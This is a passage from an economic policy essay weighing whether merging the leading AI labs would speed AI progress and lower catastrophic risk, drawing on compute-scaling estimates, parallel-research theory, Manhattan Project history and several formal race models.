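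Goldstein and Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument. A model's performance rises slowly as its developer adds compute, so a model slightly behind the frontier costs far less to train than one at the frontier. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on the final training run for V3, a better model. A leading developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what its newest model can do, and only for a short time.

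The three- or four-month lags since then support Goldstein and Salib's claim that followers catch up quickly, but it is less clear that they do so cheaply. DeepSeek's $5 million figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, and labs like MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their research compute on such experiments. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves them out too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is true of copying one old model, but a lab that wants to stay a few months behind the frontier has to keep paying for new research.

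The same omission weakens their argument about fixed costs. They compare about $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion to run it for customers. Two labs with those costs would spend $12 billion between them, while one lab serving all their customers would spend $11 billion, only 8 percent less. But research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If each lab instead spent $5 billion on research and $5 billion on serving customers, combining them into one lab with a single research programme would cut total spending from $20 billion to $15 billion, or by 25 percent.

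By that calculation, AI looks more like a natural monopoly than Goldstein and Salib suggest, but only if the second research programme adds nothing. They think it adds a great deal, because leading experts disagree about how to improve AI and only letting many companies make big bets will show who is right.

They also argue that data from users hardly matters, because models now improve mainly through training on problems whose answers a computer can check. If so, having more customers wouldn't make a lab's models much better. But *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a 2026 post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed labs will gain an advantage by continually training their models on feedback from users. If that works well, the models of the labs with the most customers would improve fastest, and a merged developer would have nearly all the American customers.

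### How much does an inventor keep?

A lab's lead over its rivals limits how long it can profit from an advance. Suppose an advance would bring in the same amount each month for a year, after which newer models make it obsolete. The inventor collects all of it until a rival catches up and a share *s* of it afterwards. With a three-month lead, it keeps

(3 + 9*s*) / 12

of the total. In the earlier cost-cutting example, a competitive inventor had more to gain than a secure monopolist only if it could collect at least 62.5 percent of the royalties. To keep that much here, a lab with a three-month lead would have to hold on to half of the income after rivals caught up. A lab with a seven-month lead, like the one in cybersecurity, would need only 10 percent.

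Judging by revenue, labs seem to keep many customers even after a follower matches their older models. Chinese companies are only a few months behind but earn about a tenth as much as the two American leaders. Many customers want the best model, and the leaders keep releasing better ones, so open models remain in what Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". High revenue doesn't necessarily mean high profit, though, and customers receive much of the benefit as prices fall.

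When one leading American lab makes an advance, the others match it sooner than the open-weight labs do. If the top three merged, the inventor's lead would probably grow from weeks to several months. The merged lab would capture more of the gains from its inventions, as Schumpeter's argument requires, but the merger would also remove the rivals each lab has most reason to fear.

### Who could challenge a merged developer?

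The three leading American labs are nearly neck and neck, and the best Chinese labs are behind them. If only the top three merged, Meta and SpaceXAI would still be independent, but Meta's latest model, Muse Wonder, scored below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index in October. So the merged lab's closest rival might be Chinese.

A new American lab would find it harder to reach the frontier than xAI did. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Investors might provide a new lab with that much, though it would lack the leading model that Anthropic could show its lenders. Nearly $50 billion of debt helped pay for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before its revenue surged, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Labs can enter much more easily behind the frontier, where *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks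 324 open models.

Open weights also make Chinese labs stronger competitors in the United States. An American company that won't send its data to China can run Kimi on its own servers, so the merged developer could lose even some customers who distrust Chinese companies. This competition depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish their best models, and Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases.

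On current evidence, a merged American developer would have a lead over Chinese labs rather than a monopoly. But their three-month lag measures how fast they can match what another lab has already achieved. Copying and distillation help a lab catch up, but they can't take it past the model it is learning from. If the merged developer slowed down, Chinese labs might draw level within months and then have to make their own discoveries with far less compute. The chance that a rival will make the next breakthrough first, *p* in the earlier calculation, could therefore be much lower than the short lag suggests. Competition from these labs would put more pressure on the merged developer to keep its prices down than to invent something new.

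## Would one pooled project make faster progress than several labs?

A merged developer could use the labs' combined compute and researchers to train larger models and try more ideas, but there would be fewer independent teams. The gain is easier to calculate than the loss, but the calculation depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

### Tripling the compute

If three equal labs merged and kept the same share of their compute in research, the merged developer would have three times the research compute that each lab had. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of research compute, the merged developer would advance √3 (about 1.73) times as fast as each lab did.

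The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can turn this into months. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that a separate lab takes 18 months to get from one to the other, while its compute doubles every six months. If a merger multiplies research compute by *m*, the period lasts *T* months, where

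2^(ε*T*/6) = 1 + (2^(3ε) − 1) / *m*^ε

The exponent ε measures how strongly compute affects the pace, and Gan sets it at 0.5. With *m* at 3, the period shrinks from 18 months to about 12.5. It doesn't shrink to 10.4 months (18 divided by 1.73) because a faster lab does more of its research early, before its compute has grown as much.

The merged developer loses some or all of this gain if it cuts the share of its compute that goes to research. If it halves that share, *m* falls to 1.5 and the period lasts 15.8 months. If it cuts the share to a third of its original level, *m* falls to 1 and the gain disappears, whatever the exponent. A cut from 50 percent of compute to 10 percent would lengthen the period to 21 months. How far a lab without rivals would cut research depends on why labs race.

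The size of the gain depends heavily on the exponent. The last column of the table shows how far research productivity would have to fall, for example because of bad management, to cancel the initial increase in pace.

| Exponent, ε | Pace after tripling research compute | Length of the 18-month period | Fall in productivity that cancels the increase in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 15.0 months | 20% |
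| 0.4 | 1.55 times | 13.1 months | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 times | 12.5 months | 42% |
| 0.8 | 2.41 times | 11.0 months | 58% |
| 1 | 3 times | 10.4 months | 67% |

Real labs have different amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, pooling the top three would give the merged developer 3.8 times Anthropic's compute but only 2.6 times OpenAI's. With a lab of OpenAI's size as the baseline and an exponent of 0.5, the merged developer would finish in about 13 months.

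### What is the exponent?

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a formula to five decades of AI research output. In the formula, output rises with computing resources to the power 0.2 and with research labour to the power 0.8, so tripling compute alone would raise output by only 25 percent. But a merger that tripled compute would also triple the research staff, and because the two exponents add up to 1, tripling both would triple output. The small gain from compute alone is therefore weak evidence that merging would achieve little.

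That formula leaves out the possibility that researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ, which is an exponent on total research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by 41 percent. Researchers can't estimate λ on its own from past data, only in combination with other parameters, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Gan's 0.5 is also an assumption, so the 12.5 months is an illustration.

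In growth models of this kind, a one-off increase in resources speeds up progress for a while, but the growth rate then drifts back as the easier ideas run out. Whatever the value of λ, the merged developer ends up ahead of a separate lab by roughly the time that lab would have taken to grow to the same size. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier labs has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a lab triples in about 15 months, so merging three equal labs could give a lead of at most about 15 months, as long as AI's own contribution to research doesn't change the growth rate.

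Berg and Ho (2025) reach a similar figure by a different method in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They estimate that pooling American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. If the government also spent as large a share of national income on the project as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, the total gain would be about two years, with about half coming from consolidation. The project could then train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027.

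Berg and Ho also describe a delay that money can't easily remove. Before a very large training run, researchers test their methods at smaller sizes, and each test has to finish before they can use its results. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. A merged developer could run more of these tests at once, but it would still have to wait for earlier results before running the tests that depend on them.

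Labs with different strengths could gain more from merging than labs with similar ones. Suppose one lab has two units of compute and one of talent, and another has the reverse. If every experiment needs one unit of each, each lab can run one experiment, while a merged lab could run three. If compute and talent can replace each other, merging only doubles what each lab could do alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the two are strong substitutes in its main model. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements. The evidence doesn't yet show which model is right.

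### What the labs already share

The calculation so far ignores spillovers between labs. Suppose each lab can use a quarter of each rival's findings, not counting what it had already discovered itself. Each of three labs then already benefits from 1.5 labs' research, and merging only doubles that. With an exponent of 0.5, the 18-month period shrinks to 14.4 months rather than 12.5. If each lab can use half of its rivals' findings, the period shrinks to 15.8 months.

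Training fewer final models would save little compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If three labs that each used that share merged and trained one model of the same size instead of three, they would free less than 7 percent of their combined research and development compute. Any larger saving would have to come from cutting overlapping experiments, which outsiders can't count because labs keep most of their experiments secret.

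Some duplicated work is also useful. Two labs that get the same result independently can both trust it more, and conflicting results can reveal a mistake.

### The value of trying several approaches

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson worked out when duplication is worth paying for. Early estimates of the cost and performance of military equipment were often badly wrong, so he argued that a buyer should start several designs, learn from the early work and then pay to finish only the best one.

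For example, suppose there are three approaches to a problem, and each is equally likely to take 12, 18 or 24 months. A quick prototype shows how long an approach will take, at 5 percent of the cost of a full project. A developer that picks one approach without testing the others takes 18 months on average. One that builds all three prototypes and continues with the fastest approach takes 14 months on average and spends 10 percent more. Parallel work is most valuable when the early stage is cheap and informative and the approaches are very different. Parallel work is worth much less for a frontier training run, where the expensive part comes first and the result comes at the end.

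A merged developer could follow Nelson's advice, and in one respect it has more reason to than separate labs do. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competing firms tend to choose research projects that are too similar. Suppose a familiar approach has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it works, any lab using it succeeds. An unusual approach has an independent 30 percent chance. The prize is worth 1, and if two labs both succeed, they split it.

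If both labs use the familiar approach, each expects to earn 0.25. A lab that switched to the unusual one would expect only 0.225, so neither switches, and the chance of a success is 50 percent. Switching would also raise the other lab's expected earnings from 0.25 to 0.425, but a separate lab ignores that gain. A merged developer would count it and put one team on each approach, raising the chance of a success to 65 percent. In the model by Moraga-González and colleagues, merging firms move scientists towards less profitable projects for a similar reason.

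The number of owners may not matter at all. In *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (1987), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz let each firm run as many projects as it likes. A firm earns a profit only if no other firm succeeds, because two successful firms would undercut each other until neither made money. Suppose every project costs 0.1 and has an independent 30 percent chance of winning a prize of 1. If *N* projects are already under way, another one pays only when all of them fail, so it is worth

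0.3 × 0.7^*N*

The first project is worth 0.3, the fourth 0.103 and the fifth 0.072. The market therefore runs four projects, and at least one succeeds 76 percent of the time. This holds whether one firm owns all four or four firms own one each, because an extra project adds nothing for its owner when another has succeeded, whether that other project belongs to the same firm or a rival.

The two-lab example based on Federico and colleagues gave a different answer because labs that both succeeded still earned 0.25 each. If they earned nothing in that case, separate labs would also choose a 33.3 percent chance of success, and merging would change nothing. AI labs are closer to the original example, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell good models at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz's result also leaves out existing profits, so Arrow's replacement effect does not arise. The result does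 show that fewer firms need not mean fewer approaches.

But someone has to recognise that an approach is worth trying. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations in which any of several people can approve an idea with ones in which all of them have to. Suppose the managers of any one lab would back a good but strange idea 30 percent of the time. If three labs judge it independently, at least one will back it 66 percent of the time. A merged project with a single management would back it 30 percent of the time, and one with three layers of approval less than 3 percent. The extra layers would also reject more bad ideas. If each manager would back a bad idea 10 percent of the time, at least one of the three labs would pursue it 27 percent of the time, and the layered project 0.1 percent.

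Several labs suit a field where good ideas look strange and are cheap to try, but a single careful management is better when a bad choice is ruinously expensive. Frontier AI partly fits both descriptions, since it involves many cheap experiments and a few enormous training runs.

### Uranium and hydrogen bombs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a single AI project, and it pursued several methods at once. In May 1942 the scientists in charge couldn't tell which method of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing five. Three separated the useful form of uranium from the rest, using centrifuges, magnets or a porous barrier. The other two made plutonium in reactors. The project dropped the centrifuge that November but built huge plants for both the magnetic method and the barrier method, for roughly $500 million each.

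Neither plant alone produced enough in time. In 1944 the project's leaders learned how far the Navy had got with thermal diffusion, a fourth uranium method that the project had not pursued. They quickly built a plant for it, and in 1945 ran the uranium through all three plants in sequence. When the scientists designing the bombs at Los Alamos found in 1944 that their first plutonium bomb design wouldn't work, they also had a second one already under way.

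One organisation can therefore keep several approaches alive if it has enough money and is afraid enough of failure. It can also combine them, which would have been hard for rival companies guarding their secrets. Yet one of the methods the Manhattan Project needed came from an outside team. Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that the project didn't merge successful competitors. It turned a small research effort into an industry, and the spending alone would have sped up the work.

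The United States later deliberately created a competitor to Los Alamos. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, objected that a second laboratory would divide a small supply of experts. It opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

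Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later without needing Livermore's help, although the prospect of a rival may have sped up its work. Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in 1953, failed. Its main success was a warhead small enough for a submarine's missile, which Teller promised the Navy in 1956, when Los Alamos was more cautious. Submarines carried Livermore's design from 1960, but engineers later found that many of those warheads might not have exploded.

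Livermore is better evidence for having a second team than for having a second owner, because the same government agency paid for both laboratories and the University of California managed both. A merged AI developer could also keep two rival teams, but its managers would have to keep paying for the duplication, and the advisers' objection would come up at every budget.

### Management and departures

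In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the gain from pooled compute against three things that might slow a single project down. It would probably be more bureaucratic, having fewer projects could reduce innovation, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. China might also centralise its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. Hadshar and Davidson don't estimate any of these effects or say whether the United States would end up faster or slower.

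They also doubt that a government would use a bigger lead to pause, which is what the later consortium plan intends. A government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to stop. A faster project would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, so it would have had less time to prepare than several labs at the same level of capability. Comparing the two on the same date can therefore be misleading.

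One objection is that the note gives too little weight to management. An AI project depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which results to trust and how to fix a failing training run. Two teams with the same compute could therefore progress at very different speeds. With several labs, the frontier moves at the pace of the best one, and nobody has to know in advance which lab that will be.

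This advantage could be large. If labs' productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the best of three labs is on average about 25 percent more productive than a typical one. A merged developer with typical productivity would then advance 1.38 times as fast as the best lab, not 1.73 times. With an exponent of 0.2, it would advance slightly more slowly than the best lab. The merged developer could put the best lab's managers in charge, but it would have no outside rival to compare them with to see whether they were still the best.

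Google has tried a smaller merger of this kind. In 2023 it combined its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and it has since remained one of the three leading developers. We can't tell whether it would have done better with two groups. In August 2026 four senior researchers, including both leaders of its Gemini models, left to found a company called Discovery Loop (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). There is no evidence that the merger drove them out.

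One of the four, Jeff Dean, gave reasons that would apply to any very large lab. He said that everyone in a small company can concentrate on one goal without a large organisation's distractions (Liu, 2026, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*). Cloud computing also lets a small, well-funded team get a lot of compute. Google invested in the new company and agreed to supply it with compute, so the researchers' work may still benefit Google.

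If research output rises with labour to the power 0.8, a merged developer that lost a fifth of its researchers would produce about 16 percent less research. The wider field would lose less if those researchers could start again elsewhere. Under a consortium with a ban on outside training runs, they could not build a competing frontier model, and dissatisfied researchers might stay and do less work.

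### The case for big firms

Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that size speeds up progress (*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, 2026). He follows Schumpeter in saying that innovation shapes markets as well as being shaped by them. He cites studies in which research spending or other signs of innovation rose after mergers in hard drives and cloud computing, and others in which people used and cited a start-up's technology more after a large company bought it. He also says start-ups innovate more when they hope a large company will buy them. He would put the burden of proof on those who want to block a merger.

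This is a reasonable case against treating every large technology firm as a threat to innovation, but it only weakly supports merging the leading labs. Jamison gives no figures for AI labs. Three competitors remained after the hard-drive mergers, and most of the other deals combined a large firm with a start-up. The prospect of a sale would probably be a weaker incentive for start-ups if one merged developer were the only likely buyer, because it could offer less.

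Jamison also objects that counting firms treats them as interchangeable, when innovation makes them different. That is a fair criticism of crude antitrust rules. But if labs are that different, merging them could do more harm, because each may be pursuing something the others would not.

### When AI does the research

The balance could change as AI systems take over more of the research. Labs can run AI researchers on the same chips that run experiments, so compute becomes a source of labour too. Pooling compute would then pool most of the workforce, and losing a few people would matter less.

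AI research could also become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if no chips or people were added. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of general capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they think it is rising. In Tadepalli's model, the acceleration is self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability.

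Under Tadepalli's condition, this acceleration depends on whether each doubling of research effort makes AI more than twice as efficient, and whether AI learns new research tasks quickly enough. The condition doesn't include the number of researchers or the amount of compute, so a merger could bring an acceleration forward without determining whether one happens. For example, if compute stayed constant during Gan's 18-month period, starting with three times as much would shorten the period to 10.4 months.

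A merger could still change whether the condition is met, by changing how much research effort is wasted. Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 1.07, just above the required 1, which means that doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The return would rise to about 1.18 if better coordination raised λ by a tenth, and fall to 0.96 if a clumsier organisation lowered it by a tenth. Both changes are small compared with the estimate's uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52.

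Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could become the main constraint. If experiments and research labour are strong complements, a lab with plenty of AI researchers would have more ideas than it could test. Its pace would then depend almost entirely on compute for experiments, and pooling that compute would speed up progress more than the historical exponent of 0.2 implies.

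Plentiful AI labour might also make independent labs more valuable. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, whereas three labs using different models would make more varied mistakes. Quoc Le, another founder of Discovery Loop, said in an interview described by Liu that today's models are not very good at proposing truly new ideas worth trying. The company therefore plans to have people and AI suggest ideas together at first. If AI makes ideas easier to test before it makes them easier to find, Nelson's argument for trying several approaches becomes stronger, and a merged developer would need to work harder to keep its teams from thinking alike.

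## What do models of AI races say about the number of labs?

Economists have built several models of why AI labs race that suggest how far a merged developer would cut its capability research. In all the models below, one developer takes less risk than several competing labs. The models differ on whether going from four labs to three, or from three to two, reduces risk much, and in one of them it raises risk slightly.

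### The first race model

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race that later work often builds on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. A lab's capability determines how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions, and precautions slow it down. The fastest lab wins, and only the winner's precautions affect the chance of a disaster. Labs can also feel "enmity", meaning they would dislike a rival's safe victory, perhaps as much as a disaster.

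Suppose each lab's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and complete safety would use up 1 unit of capability. The labs know each other's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The second-best lab would drop all its precautions to try to win, so the best lab can stay ahead only if its precautions use up no more capability than its lead. That lead averages 1/3 with two labs, 1/4 with three and 1/5 with four. The average chance of a disaster therefore rises from 67 percent to 75 percent and then 80 percent, whereas a lab with no rivals would take every precaution.

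The size of the leader's lead matters as much as the number of labs. Enmity, meaning how much the labs mind a rival winning, matters too. If it were halved, the leader could maintain twice the level of safety with the same lead. But the model has no dates, so it can't show how a merger would change the speed of development.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. The industry's total resources stay the same regardless of the number of firms. In the model, when there are more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

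A simplified version with invented numbers behaves the same way. Equal labs share a pool of resources. AGI would arrive in one year on average if they spent the whole pool on speed, and in four years if they spent a quarter of it. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of resources the winner spent on speed. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the other labs, and a catastrophe is worth -1 to every lab. All labs discount the future by 10 percent a year.

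| Labs sharing the pool | Average wait for AGI | Chance that AGI causes a catastrophe | The same chance if every lab had twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 4.0 years | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 3.8 years | 26.5% | 26.8% |

A lab that moves resources from safety to speed gets the prize sooner, and if it has rivals, it also improves its chance of winning at their expense. The more labs there are, the more of the prize each one could take from the others. But since they all speed up together, none ends up with better odds, and the industry puts fewer resources into safety.

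The number of labs also determines whether the labs themselves can expect to gain from AGI. With two labs, each has a 39 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 22 percent chance of catastrophe, so it gains on average. With three, both chances are 25 percent, and it breaks even. With four, each has an 18 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, so it loses on average. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the break-even number, three in this example, the critical market size. Above it, firms race to build AGI even though they expect it to make them worse off.

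The labs keep racing because stopping alone wouldn't protect them. If one of the four dropped out and the others carried on, it would still face the 26 percent chance of catastrophe but have no chance of winning. Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris, adding that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that even an enormous risk doesn't deter players from deploying before the others, because the catastrophe would hurt them all equally and its size therefore cancels out of each player's decision.

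Extra resources make AGI arrive sooner with any number of labs, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical number. Below it, labs hurry partly because they want AGI sooner. If extra resources already bring it closer, hurrying gains them less, so they choose more safety. Above the critical number, labs would rather AGI came later, so they hold back slightly. Extra resources bring AGI closer whatever any one lab does, so holding back achieves less and labs put a larger share of their resources into speed.

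In the table, doubling the resources of four labs raises the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, so the reversal is small. The paper's result is about the direction of the effect, and its size depends on the numbers used. Still, the reversal explains why Dziuda would limit the number of competitors before giving the remaining ones more support.

### Three labs, each with its own compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which each lab has its own compute, so an extra lab adds to the industry's total. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research between the arrival of AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists. More capability research shortens this period but leaves safety researchers less time to learn. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

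Gan measures the benefit of going more slowly with *V*, the value of a month, which is how much one more month lowers the cumulative hazard (by 0.01 if *V* is 1 percent). The cumulative hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, added up over the whole period. In the main case, *V* is high when labs are going fast and low when they are going slowly, so a lab slows down until *V* has fallen to the point where the lab would lose as much as it gains from another month of delay.

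Suppose there are *N* equal labs and one of them considers finishing a month sooner.

First, when one lab speeds up, the industry's cumulative hazard rises. Gan assumes that each lab's project carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the increase is *V*/*N*. This puts every lab's value at risk, but the lab that speeds up counts only the risk to its own value and ignores the risk to the other labs, which is the hazard externality.

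Second, the lab gains by finishing sooner. Receiving its payoff a month earlier raises the payoff's value by a proportion *r*, the lab's monthly discount rate. The lab also becomes more likely to win a commercial prize, worth Π, that goes to only one lab. Each lab that survives also receives some other value, *B*. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on being early. The resulting gain, as a proportion of the lab's expected payoff, is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the labs' combined value.

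Third, the lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A lab will accept another month of delay only if *V* is at least as high as the right-hand side. With one lab, the second term disappears and the condition becomes *V* = *r*. Several labs that jointly chose a single research share would reach the same condition, because one of them would win the prize however fast they moved, and they would take into account the danger to all of them.

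Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times *B*. With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle for a single lab.

| Labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of compute in capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
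|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already spend all the compute that isn't reserved for safety on capability research.

The prize accounts for most of the hurdle, but it would have much less effect without the hazard externality. If the prize didn't depend on speed, three labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it caused, the chance would be 33 percent. Merging all the labs removes both forces, which multiply because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take a given risk for a third of the gain.

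These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would use half their compute for research, so the row for three labs is an assumption. The other rows show what the model implies for other numbers of labs.

The one-lab row is also hard to take literally. A developer that puts 0.06 percent of its compute into capability research has almost stopped doing that research. The developer in Gan's model can do this because no foreign lab is catching up and the model doesn't count revenue earned during the period.

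### What if the danger is smaller?

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent. A single rule for all the labs would then lower the chance to 3.8 percent, so the largest reduction it could achieve falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The three-lab hurdle is 6.9 times the coordinated one, down from 33 times. If the prize is still worth three times *B*, the hurdle is 0.25 percent for one lab, about 1.1 percent for two and 1.7 percent for three. The hurdle still rises with the number of labs, but there is less to gain from a merger.

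If the danger at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumption that three labs spend half their compute on research, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make them go faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates in this range, at 5 to 10 percent, although those aren't estimates for a full-speed race. A single developer would still want to go somewhat more slowly than three labs spending half their compute on research. At a 10 percent risk, *V* at that speed is 0.63 percent a month, above the single developer's hurdle of 0.25.

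### How far two firms go before they stop

Another kind of race model lets firms choose when to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two such firms would go before stopping.

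Each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is still developing, and it ends both firms' profits forever. If both firms stop before a disaster, they keep earning profits from what they have built. A firm therefore wants to stop when the chance of disaster per unit of time is higher than the percentage rate at which its profits would grow if it continued.

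Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the more advanced firm's final progress always falls between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit is the point where a firm level with its rival would want to stop if it thought the rival was stopping too. Neither firm goes further, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The race never ends before that point, because in the model a more advanced rival gives a firm more reason to continue.

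In one of their examples, these points are far apart. Each step forward raises the market's value to a firm by about 30 percent and wins it customers from its rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 per step and rises by about half with each step.

| Who decides when to stop | Growth in profits from continuing | Stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of both firms | 0.30 | 1.0 steps | 22% |
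| A firm whose rival is stuck at the start (the floor) | 0.43 at the stopping point | 1.9 steps | 44% |
| Two level firms (the ceiling) | 0.80 | 3.5 steps | 78% |

The firm at the floor, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist, has a rival that has stopped improving but still has customers. The leader can win those customers by continuing to improve. A merged firm already has them, so it gains only from the growing value of the market and stops earlier, when the hazard reaches 0.30. The first row uses their formula for two firms that agree to stop together, which is closer to a merger. Treating the floor as the result of a merger would double the estimated risk in this example.

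The argument for the ceiling also applies to more than two firms. In this example, the chance of disaster at the ceiling rises to 85 percent with three firms and 88 percent with four. These are upper limits, and firms may stop earlier. But in the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for two firms with these numbers, both reach the ceiling.

Real labs can't always see whether their rivals have stopped. If firms find out too slowly, the model has outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A merged firm doesn't have this problem because it has no rival to monitor.

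Stopping might not end the danger, either, because a lab's existing models could still cause a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms would then respond to how fast the risk is growing, not to how high it is, because a firm already facing a lot of danger has less to lose from adding a little more. In the example above, the ceiling would disappear, while a single owner would still stop after one step and then face the same danger every year.

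### Could two labs be worse than three?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that one developer is still the safest, but two are the most reckless, and adding rivals beyond two makes everyone more careful. This makes partial mergers look worse. Polborn also worked on the fixed-pool model, where fewer firms are always safer, so the two results differ because of the models' assumptions.

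In Polborn's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold beyond which it would destroy everyone. Polborn compares this to some Manhattan Project scientists' fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That danger depended on the most powerful bomb anyone set off, so more teams testing weaker bombs would not have increased it.

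Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and making a technology 1 percent stronger improves its odds against a rival by about 35 percent. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent, and it falls to 39 percent with three, 35 percent with four and 21 percent with ten.

A small advantage matters most when two developers are level, because each has an even chance of winning and a slight edge can easily decide the race. A slight edge over nine other developers is worth less. But a developer that takes more risk than the rest bears the full extra risk to its own survival, however many others would die with it. In Gan's main case, by contrast, adding a lab means each lab causes a smaller share of the total danger, so a lab that speeds up puts itself at less risk.

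Polborn's result holds if every developer values winning no more than it fears a catastrophe. It also requires developers to settle on the most careful outcome that competition allows. Complete recklessness is always possible too, because one careful developer can't reduce the danger when the others are reckless.

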